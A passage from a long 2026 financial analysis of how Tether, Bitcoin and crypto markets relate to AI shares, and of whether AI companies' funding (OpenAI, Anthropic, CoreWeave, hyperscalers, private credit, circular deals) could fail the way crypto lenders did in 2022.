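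Holders have been withdrawing money, but slowly. USDT's supply fell by $8.31 billion in the 30 days to 12 November, to $175.65 billion, and stablecoins as a whole had their steepest monthly fall since May 2022 (EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Stablecoin Market Totals About $290 Billion as Tether USDt Loses $6.6 Billion* (2026) compares a 60-day drop of $6.6 billion with one of $3.2 billion after FTX collapsed. The recent drop was a smaller share of Tether's tokens, less than 4% compared with nearly 5% after FTX, because Tether was much smaller then.

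The peg has held through most of this. USDT traded at $0.9995 on 31 October, according to Daodu, and at $0.9986 on 25 November, according to Basis Desk's *Stablecoin Redemptions Hit $12B Over 30 Days* (2026). After a 0.1% fee, a large redeemer who bought at the lower price would make about $400 on a million tokens, which is close to the point where the trade stops being worthwhile.

### The new US law and what nobody knows yet

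In July 2025 the United States passed its first stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act. An issuer licensed under it must hold a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similar assets for every token. Bitcoin, gold and ordinary secured loans don't count, so Tether's current reserves wouldn't fully qualify. The law also bars issuers from paying interest to holders, which protects Tether's profits from rivals that might otherwise have shared theirs with customers.

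The main rules take effect in January 2027. Tether issues USDT from El Salvador, and foreign issuers can keep access to American customers only if US officials accept their home country's rules as comparable. An American bank issues USAT, Tether's separate token for the US market. If USDT lost access to US exchanges, many holders might want to redeem at once, though most of its growth has come from elsewhere.

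Nobody outside Tether can say whether it was solvent in May 2022. KPMG's opinion covers 2025, and Tether's profits since the run could have made up a shortfall of several billion dollars, leaving no sign of it in today's balance sheet.

It is also unclear how Tether would cope with a much bigger run than the one in 2022. On its September figures, it could have paid off half of its tokens from Treasury bills alone. Bills would then have made up about 40% of its remaining reserves, down from about 70%, and the remaining holders would have depended far more on gold, bitcoin and loans.

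## Why Bitcoin recovered, and whether it falls with AI shares

Bitcoin rose about eightfold, from roughly $15,500 in November 2022 to a record just above $126,000 in October 2025. Tether's survival removed one reason for a collapse without giving anyone a new reason to buy. People have credited the recovery to the end of forced selling, new investment funds, a friendlier US government and companies that bought bitcoin in bulk. Splitting the rise by date helps show how much each could have contributed.

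| Period | Bitcoin's price | Multiplied by about | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to mid-June 2023 | $15,500 to $25,000 | 1.6 | FTX has failed; several banks and lenders follow |
| Mid-June 2023 to 10 January 2024 | $25,000 to $46,000 | 1.8 | Investors expect US funds that hold bitcoin |
| 10 January to 5 November 2024 | $46,000 to $69,000 | 1.5 | The funds start trading |
| 5 November 2024 to October 2025 | $69,000 to $126,000 | 1.8 | Donald Trump wins the election; companies buy heavily |

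The best-supported explanation for Bitcoin's recovery is buying by exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares people can buy through an ordinary stockbroker. In January 2024 US regulators approved ETFs that hold bitcoin itself. When more money enters such a fund than leaves it, the fund has to buy coins. Investors put in about $35 billion more than they withdrew that year. Some of this was not new demand, because hedge funds bought ETF shares while betting against Bitcoin in the futures market to profit from the gap between the two prices.

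But Bitcoin had tripled before the funds began trading. Part of the rise came from anticipation, since BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had applied in June 2023 to launch one. The price was already up 60% before BlackRock applied.

The end of forced selling is the best explanation for that early rise. By late 2022 the most indebted crypto firms had failed, and no remaining seller was as large as FTX. Bitcoin didn't fall to a new low when the lender Genesis went bankrupt in January 2023, or when the banks Silvergate and Signature closed that March. The end of forced selling helps explain why the price stopped falling, but it can't explain an eightfold rise.

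US policy mattered most in late 2024. Trump had promised to support crypto, and Bitcoin rose from about $69,000 on election day to more than $100,000 a month later, a much bigger gain than shares made. His later actions helped the price less. In March 2025 he ordered a national bitcoin reserve made up of coins the government had already seized, with no commitment to buy more. By April, Bitcoin was about 30% below its January high.

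Corporate buyers probably added to the rise but did not start it. The largest, the software company Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), spent about $22 billion on bitcoin in 2024. It could do this because investors valued its shares at more than the bitcoin it held. Suppose a company has $100 million in bitcoin and its shares are worth $200 million. It sells $20 million of new shares and uses the money to buy bitcoin. It now has 20% more bitcoin but only 10% more shares, so each share has about 9% more bitcoin behind it. This works only while the shares are worth more than the bitcoin, and investors are most willing to pay that premium when bitcoin's price is rising.

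The "halving" of April 2024, which many Bitcoin supporters also credit for the recovery, is a poor explanation. It cut the number of new coins from about 900 a day to 450. At $65,000 each, the 450 fewer coins were worth $29 million a day, less than a third of what the funds took in on an average day that year. Investors had also known for years roughly when the halving would happen. Low interest rates are a poor explanation too, at least for the start of the recovery, because Bitcoin more than doubled in 2023 while the Federal Reserve was raising its main rate above 5%.

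### What did not come back

Bitcoin accounted for nearly all of the increase in crypto's total value between the peaks of 2021 and 2025. Everything else was worth around $1.7 trillion at both peaks. Stablecoins had roughly doubled to $300 billion by the 2025 peak, so the remaining tokens were worth less in total than four years earlier, although there were many more of them. Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, barely passed its 2021 record. NFTs did much worse, and at Bitcoin's peak in October 2025 the cheapest Bored Ape cost less than a tenth of what it had in 2022.

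Many customers of the failed companies also missed the recovery. FTX's bankruptcy estate valued FTX customers' claims at November 2022 prices and began paying them in cash, with interest, in February 2025. Someone who had kept one bitcoin there was owed about $20,000, but by then a bitcoin cost around $95,000.

### How closely Bitcoin moves with shares

*Correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two prices move together over a stated period. If x is Bitcoin's percentage change on a given day, y is the change in a share index, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

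r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator adds a positive number for each day when both did better than usual or both did worse, and a negative number for each day when they differed. The denominator scales the result to between -1 and 1. The square of r is the share of the variation in one price that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

How far Bitcoin falls when shares fall depends on the size of its usual moves as well as its correlation with shares. The average fall in Bitcoin for each 1% fall in the index is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of Bitcoin's typical daily move to the index's. If the correlation is 0.67 and Bitcoin's moves are usually twice as large, that average is about 1.3%.

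Tobias Adrian, Tara Iyer and Mahvash Qureshi of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that the correlation between the daily moves of Bitcoin and the S&P 500 rose from 0.01 in 2017–19 to 0.36 in 2020–21, as quoted by Ripples Nigeria. That was a large increase, but a straight-line relationship with shares still accounted for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in Bitcoin's daily moves.

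The IMF also studied whether moves in one market spill over into the other. Iyer (2022), in *Cryptic Connections*, covered US and emerging markets, and The Daily Hodl (2022) reported from the IMF's work that Bitcoin was "responsible for 17%" of the daily volatility in US share prices. "Responsible" is too strong, because such estimates measure how much one price helps predict another, and both may be reacting to the same news. Bitcoin trades at weekends, so it can fall on a Saturday because of news that share prices can't reflect until Monday. A later IMF working paper, *New Evidence on Spillovers Between Crypto Assets and Financial Markets* (2023), found that the effect usually ran from crypto to other markets but could reverse in a crisis, and that the correlation rose when investors were avoiding risk.

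Some published correlations are much higher than the IMF's. In *Institutional Adoption and Correlation Dynamics*, Wu (2025) compared Bitcoin with a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The yearly correlations were -0.13 in 2018, 0.80 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021, 0.89 in 2022 and 0.76 in 2024. These look like correlations between price levels, though Wu describes using daily returns.

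The difference matters because two prices that both climb steadily over a year will be closely correlated even if their daily moves are not. Suppose one asset gains 2% on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, another gains 2% on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and neither moves on other days. Their daily moves have a correlation of -1, but the correlation between their prices is close to 1. Wu attributes the closer link to bitcoin ETFs, which the paper dates to 2021, and to Strategy's entry into the Nasdaq-100 in December 2024. But the correlation had already reached 0.80 in 2020, before either event, and it was highest in 2022, when rising interest rates were hurting both markets.

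*The Impact of Bitcoin ETF Approval on Bitcoin's Hedging Properties* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the funds more directly, using prices from October 2023 to April 2024. It concluded that Bitcoin's correlation with the S&P 500 rose significantly after the approval. Its strongest result comes from comparing 30-day correlations before and after that date. Consecutive correlations share 29 of their 30 days, so they change slowly, and a standard test that treats them as independent will find a "break" almost anywhere. The paper's test of the daily moves themselves found no sign of a change (p = 0.867).

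By Hong and colleagues' own figures, the correlation may even have fallen. The S&P 500's typical daily move shrank from 1.7% to 0.7%, while Bitcoin's stayed at 3.2%. If Bitcoin responded to each 1% move in shares as it had before, the correlation must have dropped by more than half. Something is also wrong with the data, because the paper gives an average Bitcoin price of $26,328 for the months before approval, which is lower than almost any price in those months. *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (2026) lists several other papers that found some change around the approval date, so the funds may well have had an effect, but Hong and colleagues' paper is weak evidence for it.

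The number of days included can change the measured correlation as much as the method does. In late October 2026, as AI shares were falling, Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin Analysis*, put Bitcoin's correlation with the Nasdaq-100 at 0.67 over the previous 21 days and 0.38 over the previous 63. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the correlation over the first 42 days must have been only about 0.2. Bitcoin may have started to follow technology shares more closely in October, but 21 days is a small sample. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.86 for the 21-day figure and 0.15 to 0.57 for the 63-day figure, so chance could explain part of the difference.

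A large move on one day can also raise the correlation substantially. Suppose the index typically moves 1.2% a day, Bitcoin typically moves 2.5%, and their correlation over 29 days is 0.3. If both fall 5.5% on the thirtieth day, the correlation rises to about 0.45.

### From August to December 2026

Bitcoin lost more than half its value before AI shares began to fall. By August 2026 it was around $60,000, while chipmakers and other AI stocks were rising sharply. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed Bitcoin's weakness partly to investors selling crypto to buy AI shares.

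Bitcoin and technology shares then moved together for a while. Bitcoin was above $81,000 in mid-October, when technology shares were near their peak, and it fell when they did.

| Date in 2026 | Technology shares | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | AI shares soaring | About $60,000, less than half its record |
| 26 October | AI shares falling | Below $80,000, down as much as 1.4% on the day |
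| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite down 5.5% | Also down 5.5%, to about $76,000 |
| 20–21 November | Market low after a sell-off | Low of about $55,130, then back above $60,000 |
| 30 November | Rising | Down to about $58,400 |
| 3 December | Nasdaq-100 up 0.89% | Low of about $50,900 |

Gerard wrote in 2024 that whenever the Nasdaq fell, Bitcoin would fall much more. On 5 November, both fell by the same percentage. Over the next two weeks, Bitcoin did fall much further, to its lowest price since September 2024, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Reclaimed $60,000 After a $1.8B Liquidation Wave* (2026).

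AI shares weren't the only thing hurting Bitcoin that autumn. At the end of October, thieves attacked the crypto exchange Binance, which estimated that $6.3 billion of assets were affected. *Bitcoin slides below $77,000 after Binance hit by biggest crypto theft* (The National, 2026) described it as the largest on record. Bitcoin had been just under $80,000 a few days earlier, so the immediate drop to below $77,000 was only a few percent, but nobody can say how much of November's selling came from people who had lost trust in exchanges.

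The fall in December had little to do with AI share prices. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to newer encryption, because AI companies had reported weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. Bitcoin closed that day at $58,868 and was below $41,000 three days later.

Each Bitcoin owner has a secret private key and a matching public key. The owner signs a transaction with the private key to spend coins, and everyone else checks the signature with the public key. Working out a private key from a public key would take today's computers impossibly long, but anyone who found a shortcut could spend other people's coins. Many owners are safer because the network shows only a scrambled version of their public key until they spend. Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million coins, a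 tenth of the total, are in wallets whose public keys are already visible, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). He cut his year-end price target from $100,000 to $60,000.

Nobody has shown publicly that AI can break Bitcoin's signatures. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that three US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said much the same about their own findings, and Bitcoin recovered to $44,600. But the companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and moving Bitcoin to new signatures would require agreement among people who answer to no central authority.

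Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) compared this explanation with two others. Traders were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, but the ten-year US government bond yield didn't change on 3 December, so rates are unlikely to explain such a large fall in one day. More than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money had also collapsed within 24 hours. That probably made the fall faster, but it doesn't explain why the fall began the morning after the warning. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) adds another possible cause from CoinDesk, that someone had moved coins out of wallets from Bitcoin's first years.

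Share prices that day support the encryption explanation. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Much as 13.5% as Cybersecurity and Chip Shares Rise* (2026) lists among the biggest gainers companies that sell protection against hackers, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, each up about 14%. Strategy, which holds a huge amount of bitcoin, fell 15.5%. Anthropic's shares rose 8.3%, although it was one of the companies whose research had frightened Bitcoin's owners. Progress in AI can therefore hurt Bitcoin without hurting AI shares the same day.

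Bitcoin lost about 27% from mid-October to the close on 2 December, and technology shares were also falling for much of that period. It then lost another 31% in three days because of a problem specific to Bitcoin.

### Bitcoin miners and AI data centres

Bitcoin and AI also share some buildings. Bitcoin miners use warehouses full of computers to compete to add the next batch of transactions to the blockchain, and the winner receives new coins. Their chips can do only the calculation that Bitcoin requires, so they are useless for AI. But the miners also have land, cooling equipment and, most importantly, large connections to the power grid, which can take years to get.

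AI companies started renting this space. Core Scientific, a miner, went bankrupt in December 2022 and came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. Within months it had signed 12-year contracts to house AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. Other miners followed, including Hut 8, which announced plans in December 2025 to build data centres for Anthropic.

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined ether, which people could then do with ordinary graphics chips. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, which AI models also require. When crypto prices slumped, the founders began renting out their chips for other work. Ethereum, the network behind ether, ended mining in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. By the time CoreWeave sold shares to the public in March 2025, it was buying Nvidia's newest chips for AI customers.

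A miner with AI tenants earns rent that doesn't depend on Bitcoin's price, so an AI bust would hurt its shareholders even if Bitcoin did well. The effect on Bitcoin should be much smaller. If miners switch off their machines, the network makes mining easier at its next adjustment, which happens about every two weeks. New coins therefore keep appearing at nearly the same rate, about 450 a day, worth $27 million at a price of $60,000. By comparison, investors withdrew an average of more than $200 million a day from US Bitcoin funds in November 2026.

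A miner in trouble could also sell coins it had saved. MARA, one of the largest, had more than 50,000 bitcoin in late 2025. If it still had them all in December 2026, they were worth about $2 billion at that month's low, a third of what investors withdrew from the funds in November.

### Shared owners and borrowed money

Investors and lenders link Bitcoin to AI shares more strongly than the buildings do. Suppose a fund owns $90 million of AI shares and $10 million of bitcoin, and has borrowed $50 million. Its lender limits the debt to half the value of the fund's assets. If the AI shares fall 10%, the fund's assets are worth $91 million, and it has to sell $9 million of them to repay part of the loan. It could raise that money by selling nearly all its bitcoin, even though nothing about Bitcoin has changed.

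Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, described this in *Bitcoin back on Nasdaq leash as AI stocks call the shots* (Gibson, 2026). He said Bitcoin "sits in the same portfolios" as the big AI companies, and that funds in a hurry sell whatever is easiest to sell. Gibson's evidence is a correlation of 0.67 between Bitcoin and the Nasdaq Composite over the 30 trading days to 16 November, a period that includes the sharp fall of 5 November.

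The withdrawals from Bitcoin funds are consistent with Green's account. They reached a record $6.2 billion in November, according to the commentator Mark Moss in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026). But people also sell a fund because its price is falling, so the total doesn't show how many sellers were covering losses on AI shares.

Small traders also increasingly own both crypto and AI shares. In August Ryan Ho, who founded a social-trading app, said most crypto traders had begun to trade AI shares in the past few months, as platforms such as Hyperliquid added bets on them. Many of these traders use borrowed money. If someone puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy bitcoin, a 10% drop in the price would wipe out the trader's $10,000, so the exchange sells the coins before then to protect the loan. Each forced sale lowers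 the price and can trigger the next. In the 24 hours before bitcoin's rebound on 5 December, exchanges forcibly closed $4.48 billion of crypto bets, including $3.66 billion on rising prices.

Bitcoin may have followed AI shares down in early November because many of the same investors owned both and had borrowed money, but that doesn't mean it always will. In the summer, investors sold crypto to buy AI, and in December a threat to Bitcoin alone sent it down while chipmakers' shares rose. The link should be strongest when many people have bought both with borrowed money and need cash quickly. It could weaken after they have sold, because they can't be forced to sell the same coins again.

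Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, came close to this view in December 2025, when he warned that an AI bust could drag Bitcoin down in 2026 and said he saw few other major threats to it (Oramas, 2025, *Tether CEO Warns AI Bubble Could Jolt Bitcoin by 2026*). He was right that falling AI shares could hurt Bitcoin, but the theft from Binance and the encryption scare were serious threats too. He also thought that falls of 80%, like those in earlier crashes, were becoming less likely. At its low on 5 December, Bitcoin was down about 68% from its record; an 80% fall would take it to around $25,000.

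## Whether AI's funding can fail as crypto's did

Celsius, Voyager and FTX failed within days or weeks because their customers could withdraw their money at any time. AI would be as fragile only if its funders could withdraw that quickly, and although some can, most cannot. Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money may have to sell them quickly, but the companies don't have to repay anything when their shares fall.

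| Who can leave | How quickly |
|---|---|
| FTX's customers in November 2022 | At once |
| Businesses that pay Anthropic according to use | With little or no notice |
| Anthropic or SpaceX, under their computing contract | 90 days |
| Investors in many private credit funds | Usually up to 5% of the fund each quarter |
| Lenders to CoreWeave, on loans secured on chips | In instalments over about five years |
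| Holders of the bonds Meta sold in October 2025 | Between 2030 and 2065 |

Lenders can demand repayment sooner if a borrower misses a payment or breaks another term of the loan. Until then they have to wait.

Customers can leave AI companies faster than other sources of funding can, but the companies don't have to hand back money when they go, as FTX did when customers withdrew their deposits. If a business stops using Anthropic's models, Anthropic loses sales from the next month on. Losing customers can still ruin a company that has promised to buy computing power for years ahead, though it takes longer than a run on deposits.

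### The hyperscalers

A company's free cash flow is the cash its business brings in minus its capital spending. The hyperscalers used to have plenty, so they could build data centres without borrowing much. Arete Research, a London firm, expects capital spending to take nearly all the cash their businesses generate in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Meta's free cash flow has turned negative, and its shares fell in October after it reported earnings that otherwise looked strong (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta was also selling $35 billion of new stock, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

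The companies behind the AI buildout are also borrowing. The Federal Reserve examined data centre financing closely for the first time in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the debt of seven large companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

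Even so, a run on most of these companies is hard to imagine. Interest at 5% on $800 billion would be $40 billion a year, and four of the seven are putting about 18 times that into capital spending in 2026, so they could cover the interest many times over by building less. So far they have barely slowed down. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald reports that this was because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

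Contracts limit how far the seven companies can cut spending. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that they have signed but that haven't started. It also counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer has to pay for goods whether or not it takes them. None of this appears on the companies' balance sheets as debt.

The $3 trillion total is alarming partly because of how the Fed calculated it. The Fed added up the most the companies could have to pay, without discounting future payments. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, though discounted at 6% it is worth about $9.7 billion today. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%.

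Oracle is financially weaker than the others. It had more than $100 billion of debt in late 2025, and much of its expected growth came from a contract for OpenAI to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years. Its lenders are therefore relying on OpenAI to keep raising money.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading AI developers have made promises of similar size, but their finances are very different.

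| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Cash | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | Operations brought in $6.6 billion in nine months |
| Promised spending on computing | $750 billion through 2030 | $475 billion to $750 billion |
| Latest fundraising | About $11 billion by 6 November, towards a target of $20 billion | $81 billion from its stock market listing |

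*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November that its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the loss as $13.5 billion. The lower figure is probably an adjusted loss that leaves out some costs. Both figures are larger than OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

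虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI will burn 80% more cash this year than it forecast in January and expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, the $20 billion it is trying to raise, down from the $30 billion it first wanted, would last six months. OpenAI also has money left from earlier rounds, and its shareholders can't ask for theirs back, so it could not collapse in a week as FTX did. It would run short over several months. Its investors would see this happening, and it would have time to cut its spending.

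Cutting spending on computing would mean delaying or breaking contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If all of that fell due between 2027 and 2030, it would average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows very fast or investors cover the difference. Its annualised revenue did not grow in October or November. If OpenAI cancelled or reduced a contract, the companies that had borrowed to fulfil it would be hurt.

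Anthropic looks much safer on recent results. It took in more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but Sacra, a research firm, found that $21.9 billion of this was non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A company's success can increase such losses, because notes that convert into shares cost more to honour as the share price rises.

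Anthropic's margin has started to shrink. Its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. The company blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which suggests that it was short of capacity and had plenty of customers. If revenue fell 30% and computing costs stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 1.2, leaving little to pay for staff and everything else.

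Customers could cause such a fall quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to the filing for its listing (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which was around two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate and only 2% of the at least $475 billion that Anthropic has committed to its cloud suppliers. With chip leases, its commitments total as much as $750 billion.

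This resembles the mismatch at Celsius, because Anthropic sells by the day but commits to purchases years ahead. According to the filing, Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable contracts, so the amount that customers have committed to spend should grow. The growth of that amount relative to Anthropic's own purchase commitments would be a better measure of its financial safety than its revenue.

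Customers can be fickle about AI models. 虎嗅 puts OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, at 5.9% of spending through APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. GPT-6, launched two months earlier, had 23.9% at the same stage.

Some of the suppliers' contracts are easier to leave than the totals suggest. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could lose $15 billion a year of revenue and would still own the data centres.

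### CoreWeave and loans secured on chips

CoreWeave, a former crypto miner, rents out Nvidia chips and has no advertising or software business to help pay for them. It plans $37–39 billion of capital spending in 2026 on revenue of $13–13.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). In the third quarter, interest equaled 23% of its revenue. At an average interest rate of 9%, that much interest would imply about $38 billion of debt.

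CoreWeave has customers for the computing capacity it is building. They have signed contracts worth $132.5 billion, about ten times the company's expected revenue for the year. But CoreWeave will collect that money only if its customers can pay, and by September 2025 OpenAI alone had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing.

Those customers have also begun to finance CoreWeave by paying in advance. They paid it $2.1 billion this way in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company expects $9 billion of prepayments. These payments work like loans from customers, so CoreWeave depends less on other lenders. But if AI developers ran short of cash, they would probably stop paying in advance just when CoreWeave would find it hardest to borrow elsewhere.

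CoreWeave sold two bonds in 2025, one paying 9.25% and due in 2030, the other paying 9% and due in 2031. Both are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular chips. In November 2026 the company ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It raised its revenue forecast at the same time, so it may simply prefer cheaper loans. But CoreWeave spends almost three times its revenue and needs to borrow every few months, so it could get into trouble well before 2030.

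Most of its borrowing is secured on chips and on contracts with the customers who use them. An example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong. A cloud firm buys $100 million of chips and borrows $80 million at 10%, repayable in four equal yearly instalments. Its customer has signed for the same four years, and the customer's payments leave the firm $28 million a year after running costs. The loan repayments are $25.2 million a year, so the firm can make them with $2.8 million to spare.

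After two years, the firm still owes $43.8 million. If the customer goes bankrupt then and nobody else wants the computing, the lender can take the chips. In a strong market, the used chips might sell for $45 million, and the lender would lose nothing. But the customer is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak and other firms are selling chips too. If the lender's chips sell for $20 million, it loses almost $24 million.

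A fall in chip prices would do much less harm as long as the customer kept paying. Crypto lenders often took bitcoin as collateral and could demand more of it, or sell what they held, whenever its price dropped. Loans secured on chips generally work more like a mortgage, where the borrower can owe more than the house is worth and keep making payments. So a new Nvidia chip that made older ones nearly worthless wouldn't immediately cause defaults, but firms would lose income when their contracts ended and they had to rent out the older chips at lower prices.

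Buildings carry a different risk because developers often finance construction with a loan that falls due a few years later, expecting to replace it with a longer one once the tenant has moved in. If lenders have lost faith in the tenant by then, the developer can't repay, even if it has never missed an interest payment.

### Private credit and separate companies

Much of the riskier lending comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. The Fed found that private credit funds, life insurers and funds that buy low-rated bonds held the riskier parts of data centre debt.

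Private credit funds are the part of AI's financing where something like a run could happen. Many promise investors regular chances to withdraw, although the funds' loans take years to be repaid. In late 2026, investors were already withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's report.

The limits make a run very slow. If every investor wanted to leave a fund that paid out 5% of what remained each quarter, the fund would pay out about 19% of its money in the first year and take more than three years to pay out half. FTX's customers withdrew a quarter of all their funds in a day. But a fund that uses its loan repayments to pay departing investors can't use them to make new loans. Its existing borrowers are safe until their loans fall due, but the fund may then have nothing to lend them.

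Some borrowing is done by separate companies set up for one project, such as the one that owns Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of that company and Meta kept 20%. The company raised about $27 billion by selling bonds that run until 2049. Meta leases the buildings for four years at a time and can then renew or leave. If it leaves early and the site has lost too much value, Meta has to cover part of the loss.

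Hyperion's bondholders would have to worry only if Meta both declined to renew its lease and could not honour its guarantee. A reported plan for Anthropic in June 2026 was similar, with about $35 billion of notes and a promise from the chipmaker Broadcom to support the equipment's resale value (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*). Google has backed leases for Anthropic in Kentucky (Brinsa, 2026, *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*). Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing, so it would lose in three ways if Anthropic failed.

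Barr warned that this complexity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." Crypto had the same problem in 2022, when outsiders learned mostly from bankruptcy filings who had lent to Three Arrows. The companies in AI's funding chain file more financial accounts, but a reader would have to combine many of them to work out who would bear a particular loss.

### Circular financing

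In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is one of the largest and oldest examples in AI.

Microsoft promised OpenAI about $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and owned roughly 27% of the company after it reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI used the money, plus money from customers and other investors, to buy computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft counted those payments as sales and built more data centres, partly to serve OpenAI. The additional computing power helped OpenAI make better models and attract customers, which raised the value of Microsoft's stake.

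OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, show how much money was circulating between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI in 2025 than the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI in all previous years, so its own money can't explain most of its sales to OpenAI.

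OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, enough to cover 38% of its costs, and investors had to cover most of the rest. If OpenAI paid Microsoft in the same proportions, about $6 billion of the roughly $16 billion it paid Microsoft came from customers. This estimate is rough because some of OpenAI's costs don't use up cash, but it suggests that well over half of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI that year depended on investors' willingness to keep paying.

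In an arrangement that looks similar, Alameda used FTX's own token, FTT, as collateral for loans. FTT's price depended on confidence in FTX, which depended partly on Alameda, which held the token. When customers began to doubt one of the three, the token and both companies lost value together.

Microsoft is in a similar position because, if OpenAI failed, it would lose a cloud customer and an investment at once. But OpenAI used the computing it paid for to serve people, more than 100 million of whom now pay for ChatGPT. Microsoft could also rent its data centres to somebody else, though perhaps for much less. Nobody outside FTX had much use for FTT, so Alameda's lenders were left with almost nothing.

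Chipmakers' guarantees resemble FTT more than Microsoft's investment does. 樊 reports the Fed's finding that chip designers often guarantee their chips' future value so that customers can borrow against them. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion at SB Energy's campus in Ohio, and would have to pay if certain tenants went bankrupt or failed to pay their rent. Tenants are most likely to do that in a slump, when Nvidia's sales would be falling too, so a guarantee from the company that sold the collateral is weakest when lenders are most likely to need it.

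Nvidia can afford much of this for now. It made more than $100 billion in profit in the year to January 2026, and the Ohio guarantee takes effect only as leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Still, a lender should not treat the chip and the guarantee as independent protections.

Circular deals also make it harder to tell how much people want AI, as the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned. A supplier's sales to customers who pay out of their own revenue would be a better measure of demand than its total sales, but few suppliers publish that figure.

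### Who would lose money

Crypto's collapse reached the banking system mainly through two US banks. Silvergate, in California, held deposits for exchanges and other crypto firms. After FTX failed, those customers' deposits fell from $11.9 billion at the end of September 2022 to $3.8 billion three months later. Silvergate had put much of the money into bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose, and it lost more than $700 million selling them to pay its customers. In March 2023 it announced it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full.

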